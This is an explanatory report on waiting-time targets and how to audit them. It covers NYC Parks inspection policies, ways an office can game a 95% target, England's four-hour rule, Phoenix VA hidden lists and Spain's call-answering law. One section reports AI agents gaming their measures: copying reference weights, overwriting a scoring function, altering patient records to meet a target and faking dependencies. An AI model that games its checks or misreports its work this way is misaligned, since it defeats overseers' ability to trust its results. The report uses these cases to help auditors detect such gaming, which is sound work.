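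The efficiency loss is the total cost over all requests. The equity loss is the difference between the boroughs with the highest and lowest cost in each category, summed over the categories. A search program tried thousands of policies, using the scores of earlier ones to pick the next. The table shows three of the policies it found, tested on later years as well. Each figure is a fraction of the loss from the department's actual inspections that year, so lower is better. Liu and Garg left out 2020 because a tropical storm dominated the requests.

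| Year | Loss | Most efficient | Most equal | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (design) | Efficiency | 0.800 | 0.902 | 0.808 |
| | Equity | 0.825 | 0.426 | 0.447 |
| 2021 (test) | Efficiency | 0.758 | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| | Equity | 0.664 | 0.457 | 0.521 |
| 2022 (test) | Efficiency | 0.660 | 0.718 | 0.665 |
| | Equity | 0.621 | 0.532 | 0.495 |

In 2019, the most equal policy had an efficiency loss 12.8% higher than the most efficient one. The balanced policy achieved about 95% of the same improvement in equity with a loss only 1% higher. It also beat the department's record on both measures in all three years, so its advantage wasn't specific to 2019. The ranking of the three policies was less stable, and in 2021 the "most equal" policy was also the most efficient. The lower figures for later years don't mean that the policies got better, because they are relative to the department's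 own results, which also changed.

Reports of illegal tree damage show how both measures can improve together. In 2019, the department inspected about half of these reports in Manhattan and Staten Island and 91% in Brooklyn. The balanced policy inspects nearly all of them in every borough, which lowers the total cost and closes the gap between boroughs.

### Where the inspections come from

Borough budgets change little under the balanced policy. Manhattan's share of inspections rises from 7.2% to 9.1% and the Bronx's falls from 11.6% to 9.2%, with smaller changes elsewhere. Most of the efficiency gain seems to come from putting high-priority categories even further ahead of the rest. When Liu and Garg rescored the same policy with equal weights for all categories, its efficiency was 3% worse than the department's record, but its equity loss was still 41% lower. With weights more extreme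 than the originals, the price of equity reached 32%.

Much of this gain comes from leaving more pruning requests uninspected. In 2019, the department inspected 85% of pruning requests in the Bronx and 24% in Queens. Under the balanced policy, those figures fall to 10% and 7%. The average delay for a pruning request in Queens is then counted as 94 days, 93 of which come from the penalty for requests that nobody inspects. Much of the policy's effect therefore comes from deciding which requests never get a response, even though the study is about response times.

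A higher penalty for uninspected requests didn't fix this. The search favored the high-priority categories even more and dropped more requests from the others. Liu and Garg suggest a penalty that rises faster as the dropped share grows, or a direct limit on that share. The department's own approach is to set aside a few months with extra staff to clear old, low-priority requests.

The equity measure can also improve overall while one category becomes less equal, if other categories improve enough. Under the balanced policy, inspectors visit 99% of root, sewer and sidewalk problems in Manhattan but only 11–26% in the other boroughs. If we apply the cost formula, without the priority weight, to the published results, the gap between the best and worst boroughs in this category grows from 39 days to 90 and accounts for about 70% of the remaining equity loss. Even the "most equal" policy inspects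 all of these requests in Brooklyn and Manhattan but only 11% in Queens. The search may have missed more equal policies, since inspecting a similar share everywhere would remove most of this gap. A city that used this objective should add a limit for each category.

### How far to trust the gains

The simulation compares median delays, so it doesn't test the city's promises, which are supposed to hold for 85–95% of requests. Liu and Garg repeated the search with the 75th percentile and again found policies that beat the department's record on both measures, but they didn't test higher percentiles. If only the longest waits counted, a policy could score well by discarding old requests.

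Equity here means equity between boroughs. Each borough has rich and poor neighborhoods, so a policy could equalize the borough figures while low-income residents or a racial group waited longer in all five. Liu and Garg map the costs by census tract and find that costs fall in most tracts, but they don't compare income or racial groups. The measured delays run from the first report to the inspection. They leave out the time before anyone reports a problem, which is longer in some neighborhoods than in others, and the wait for any repair after the inspection.

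The size of the gains is also uncertain, because the comparison is between simulated and real inspections. Under the balanced policy, the median simulated delay for illegal tree damage is zero days in every borough. Some of the apparent gain may arise because the simulation leaves out the way real inspectors have to travel and combine nearby visits. Running the department's existing policy through the same simulation would give a fairer baseline.

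NYC Parks hasn't tried any of these policies. When Liu and Garg updated their paper in 2026, the agency was still revising its SLAs and had not used their results. Liu and Garg found that showing officials what different policies would do was more useful than explaining the formulas, because people who know the work can often recognize a bad outcome even if they couldn't have written the objective that rules it out.

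## Check that the promise is kept and not merely reported

An office with a waiting target can improve its results by serving people sooner or by changing which waits count. New York's parks department, for example, measures the wait for urgent tree repairs only from the inspection. An auditor has to find out how much of a good result comes from shorter waits.

### Seven ways to reach 95%

Suppose a benefits office promises to start 95% of complex claims within 60 days. This month 100 claims reach that limit. The office can start 80 of them on time, and the other 20 will be late. It could still report 95% in any of these ways:

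| Method | What the office does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop old cases | Closes 16 late claims as inactive | 80/84 = 95.2% |
| Restart the clock | Asks 15 applicants for a new form and counts from their reply | 95/100 = 95% |
| Refuse entry | Turns away 16 applicants whose claims would have been late | 80/84 = 95.2% |
| Move staff | Takes caseworkers off appeals, which have no target, and starts 15 more claims on time | 95/100 = 95% |
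| Reclassify | Moves 16 late claims to a "special review" class with no target | 80/84 = 95.2% |
| Deny quickly | Denies 15 claims over a missing document before day 60 | 95/100 = 95% |
| Abandon late cases | Counts claims only when work starts, and leaves 16 late ones unopened | 80/84 = 95.2% |

Software that learns from this score will tend to find whichever of these methods it can use. Closing a claim, turning an applicant away or moving a claim to another class takes a few minutes and removes a failure from the count. The gain is largest for old and complicated claims, because they are the most likely to be late. Restarting a clock or denying a claim is just as quick, and it turns a failure into a success. Moving caseworkers off appeals does shorten the wait for 15 people, but it lengthens the wait for people with appeals, which the objective doesn't count.

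An office can abandon late claims even if it controls only the order of work. If it counts claims when it starts them, opening one more late claim lowers the result from 80/84 (95.2%) to 80/85 (94.1%). If it counts each claim on the day the claim reaches the limit, opening a late one doesn't change the result. Either way, a percentile target gives the office no reason to serve someone who has already waited past the limit.

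A designer can rule out several of these methods by restricting what the software can do. A program that only puts claims in order can't close, deny or relabel them, but employees working under the same target still can.

### England's four-hour target

In 2004 England began requiring hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the share to 95% in 2010. Managers who kept missing the target risked losing their jobs, and hospitals paid fines.

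Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They found a large spike in departures just before the four-hour target. There were no usable records from before the target and no hospitals without it, so they had to estimate when patients would have left without it. They counted departures in ten-minute intervals, fitted a smooth curve to the intervals before 180 minutes and after 400, and extended it across the gap. By this estimate, the target shortened visits in the gap by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients who left within four hours only because of it.

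Staff could have produced the spike by writing down false times. If they recorded the true times, each final digit of the minutes, from 0 to 9, should appear about equally often. This test suggested that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, even though a little falsification would have spared them the fines.

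Hospitals achieved some of the speed by admitting patients to a ward, which stops the clock. Admissions rose by 4.6 percentage points among the affected patients, but procedures and days in the hospital did not increase significantly. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the extra admissions were largely placeholders. These admissions raised what the government paid for inpatient care by about $126 per patient.

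Even so, deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. To find out why, Gruber and colleagues compared patients by diagnosis and by how crowded the wards were. Patients with more severe diagnoses had larger reductions in both waits and deaths, though the target raised their admissions no more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but the effect on deaths was about the same. Both comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates that the target led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

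These estimates assume that the target did not affect patients outside the gap. Doctors did shift their attention from new arrivals to patients close to the limit, but apparently only from new arrivals who were themselves likely to stay more than three hours. The estimates also assume that the patients whom hospitals hurried were otherwise similar to those who stayed past four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who came by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated fall in deaths too small.

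The target did nothing for patients once they had waited more than four hours. According to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, a study of more than five million patients in England found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by 6–8 hours. The study was observational, so sicker patients may account for some of the difference. But if the harm keeps growing after four hours, a hospital needs a second measure for patients who have already waited past the target.

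### Hidden waiting lists in Phoenix

Records at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, understated how long patients waited. The Department of Veterans Affairs aimed to see new patients within 14 days, and reported waits counted toward managers' awards and raises. The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), traced the first primary care appointments of 226 veterans. It found an average wait of 115 days, compared with 24 in the hospital's data. About 84% of the veterans had waited more than 14 days, compared with 43% in the hospital's data. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official electronic list.

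In one trick the investigators describe, staff found the next open appointment, asked whether the veteran would accept it, and then recorded that date as the one the veteran had wanted, so the recorded wait was zero. Casey's *Inspector General Finds Problems at US Department of Veterans Affairs' Medical Facilities* (2014) reports that staff also kept several lists to hide the delays, and that the inspector general had issued 18 reports on scheduling and care problems at veterans' hospitals since 2005. News reports had linked the secret lists to as many as 40 deaths. The final report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), found serious failures of care but could not conclusively attribute deaths to the delays.

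English hospitals probably had less room to falsify waits than Phoenix did, because an emergency patient's clock starts when they walk in and many employees can see how long they have been there. In Phoenix, a scheduler typed in the date the wait began, and the patient was at home. An office that wants reliable figures should have its systems record the date of first contact automatically and log every later change to it.

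### AI agents that satisfy the measure

Software can also score well without doing the work. In one test by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, an agent has to speed up a program that trains a language model. According to the instructions that BlueDot quotes, the score depends on how many seconds the program takes, and counts only if the trained model's weights (its internal numbers) are close to those of a reference model. An agent can satisfy both conditions by copying the reference weights and skipping the training. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts that METR found models gamed this task in almost 100% of runs.

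The rate depends heavily on the task. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in only 0.7% of runs on a broader set of tasks. In one run, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always returned a perfect score. In the training task, the condition on the weights was supposed to guarantee that the work had been done, but it checked only the final product. An office has the same weakness if it checks only that every closed claim has a decision, because a hasty denial is also a decision.

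*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents in 40 scenarios that are closer to office work and put them under pressure to reach a performance indicator. In one scenario, a program admits only patients whose lab result is 10 or lower, and an agent decided that it needed "to correct these records". When the researchers later asked models to judge their own actions, the models often called them unethical.

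Clear instructions help, but they aren't enough. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that set up software and sometimes faked a missing component to make the setup appear to work. In small samples, telling them not to do this made it less common, but some agents broke the rule right after quoting it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, recommends that designers keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. None of these agents managed a waiting line, but an agent with permission to edit dates or close claims would have similar opportunities.

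### Tests an auditor can run

The auditor can count how many cases end on each day and compare the counts with a smooth curve, as Gruber and colleagues did, to look for a spike just before the 60-day limit. A spike can come from faster service, hasty denials or false dates. The auditor can tell these apart by checking what happened to the people whose cases ended then.

Say the office receives 200 complex claims a month and abandons the 5% that become late. It meets its target every month, but after a year 120 late claims are waiting, the oldest for about 14 months. A list of open claims by age shows this at once. If the oldest claim's age rises by a day every day, nobody is working on it.

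The auditor should plot a Kaplan–Meier survival curve for each group, showing the share of claims still open on each day. A curve that drops steeply before day 60 then stays nearly flat suggests that the office neglects claims once they are late. If the curve flattens only for people who need an interpreter, the neglect is selective. The auditor should also plot how many people the office has approved, denied or closed without a decision by each day, because a quick denial looks the same as a quick approval on a survival curve.

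**Denials and reapplications.** If the office denies applications just to meet the time limit, denials will cluster shortly before the limit, and many of the people denied will reapply and be approved. Suppose 10% of the people denied before day 50 are approved within six months of reapplying, but 40% of those denied on days 55–59 are. That would be strong evidence of premature denials. The test requires linking applications from the same person, and it misses people who never reapply.

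The auditor draws closed cases at random and asks the people involved what happened and when they first tried to apply. In Phoenix, 226 cases were enough to find an average wait almost five times the official one. If none of *n* randomly chosen cases has a problem, the true rate of problems is probably below 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 cases. The auditor should count people they can't reach as unknown, because someone who lost their home while waiting is hard to reach.

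Data from the measured queue don't show whether staff were moved, so the auditor also needs the hours worked and waiting times for every queue that shares employees with it. The Social Security audit left it to the agency to monitor these at the field offices.

### How many cases a small group needs

Survival curves for a small group can be too noisy to use, especially for the longest waits. Suppose the 95th percentile wait for most applicants is 60 days, estimated accurately from thousands of claims, and the auditor wants to know whether it is longer for a group that makes up 5% of applicants.

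The simplest test is to count how many people in the group waited more than 60 days. If there is no gap, the share is *p₀* = 0.05. If the group's 95th percentile is 75 days and its waits are exponentially distributed, the share is *p₁* = 0.05^(60/75), or 9.1%. The number of cases needed is about

*n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²*

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Of 200 complex claims a month, about 10 come from the group.

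| Group's 95th percentile | Share waiting over 60 days | Cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 days | 6.6% | 1,650 | 14 years |
| 75 days | 9.1% | 270 | 27 months |
| 90 days | 13.6% | 70 | 7 months |

A heavy tail makes this harder. Suppose, as in the earlier heavy-tail example, that the share of cases waiting longer than a given time falls by a factor of 2.8 whenever that time doubles. If the group's 95th percentile is 75 days, only 7% of its cases wait more than 60 days. Detecting that takes about 1,040 cases, or almost nine years of data.

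A quarterly report that finds "no significant difference" in the 95th percentile for this group, based on 30 claims, is almost worthless. The auditor should state the smallest gap the data could have detected. A comparison of means would need about 145 cases to detect that every wait in the group was 25% longer, and it could still miss a delay that affects only the longest waits. For a very small group, reading every late file may be more useful than any statistical test.

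Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A gap found in a broad search therefore needs confirmation in new data.

### Spain's law on answering calls

Spain's Law 10/2025 sets legally binding limits on waiting for customer service. It covers companies that provide basic services, such as water, energy, transport and mail, and other large companies that sell to consumers. The official text, BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), requires them to answer 95% of calls "de media" (on average) in under three minutes. When a customer asks for a person, a separate three-minute limit starts, also for 95% of cases. The law took effect on December 28, 2025, and companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt, according to El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela*.

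The words "on average" make the rule ambiguous. Suppose a company answers 80 of 100 calls at once, 15 after 12 minutes and 5 after an hour. It has answered only 80% within three minutes, but the 95 callers answered soonest waited 1.9 minutes on average, so the company could say it complied. Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026), a law firm's guide, takes the stricter view that at least 95% of callers who ask for a person must get one within three minutes. Even on that reading, "on average" may allow bad months. If every month had the same number of calls, a company that answered 99% on time for eleven months and 51% in the twelfth would average exactly 95%.

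The law blocks several of the tricks in the table at the start of this section. Companies can't hang up on callers because the wait is long, and a call doesn't count as answered unless the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person. For complaints, the general limit is 15 working days, and a company can't close one just because that time has run out. Companies also bear the burden of proving that they complied.

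A company could still shorten its recorded times and close more complaints by asking customers for corrections more often. If a complaint is incomplete, the company must give the customer at least ten working days to correct it, and the clock starts only after the correction. If the customer doesn't respond, the complaint counts as resolved.

The law sets no maximum wait for the slowest 5% of calls, and companies measure their results for the whole country. The law guarantees service in regional languages, but if 4% of callers asked for Galician and each waited an hour, a company that answered everyone else promptly would still have answered 96% of calls on time. Callers who are 65 or older or have a disability get priority, which protects them better than the percentage target does, though the law sets no separate limit on their wait.

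Each year an accredited auditor has to check that every published measure is within 5% of its true value. A company that answered 90.5% of calls on time could therefore report 95%, although it had almost twice as many late calls as it reported. Applying the 5% tolerance to the share of late calls instead would be much stricter.

Companies that break the law face penalties under consumer law, and the authorities consider whether a company is a repeat offender and whether it has made up for the harm. But the law doesn't set any compensation for callers who waited too long. Banks and telephone companies mainly follow the rules of their own sectors, and the articles on evaluation, audits and penalties don't apply to financial companies.

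### After a breach

When an office breaks its limit, it should first check again whether any order of work could have met it. In the invented benefits office, none could, so the office needed more capacity or longer limits rather than new software. If the limits were achievable, the problem is probably the service rule, which the office can change at little cost. In both cases, it should serve the people who have already waited past the limit before it tries to improve next month's percentage.

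Payments can give an office a reason to do that, but their effect depends on how they are calculated. In 2011–12, an English hospital that missed the 95% target in a given week paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed more than four hours. A hospital with 1,000 patients that week paid nothing if 50 of them stayed too long, but about $15,300 if 51 did. The fine was also the same whether a patient stayed five hours or twelve.

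A payment of, say, $10 for each day past the limit would avoid the jump and penalize every further day. It should go to the person who waited, who had to cover the cost of the delay. The rate should rise as a claim gets older, because a flat rate would still favor short claims. The money should come from outside the caseworker budget, or each breach would make the next one more likely.

Suspending the software makes sense when an audit finds false dates, premature denials or a growing gap that nobody can explain. The office needs a simple fallback that its employees have practiced, such as first come, first served within each class, and it should decide in advance who can order the switch. Suspension won't clear the backlog, and the average wait may rise under the simpler rule. The office also has to reopen claims that the software closed improperly and keep their original dates, so the applicants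 don't go to the back of the line.
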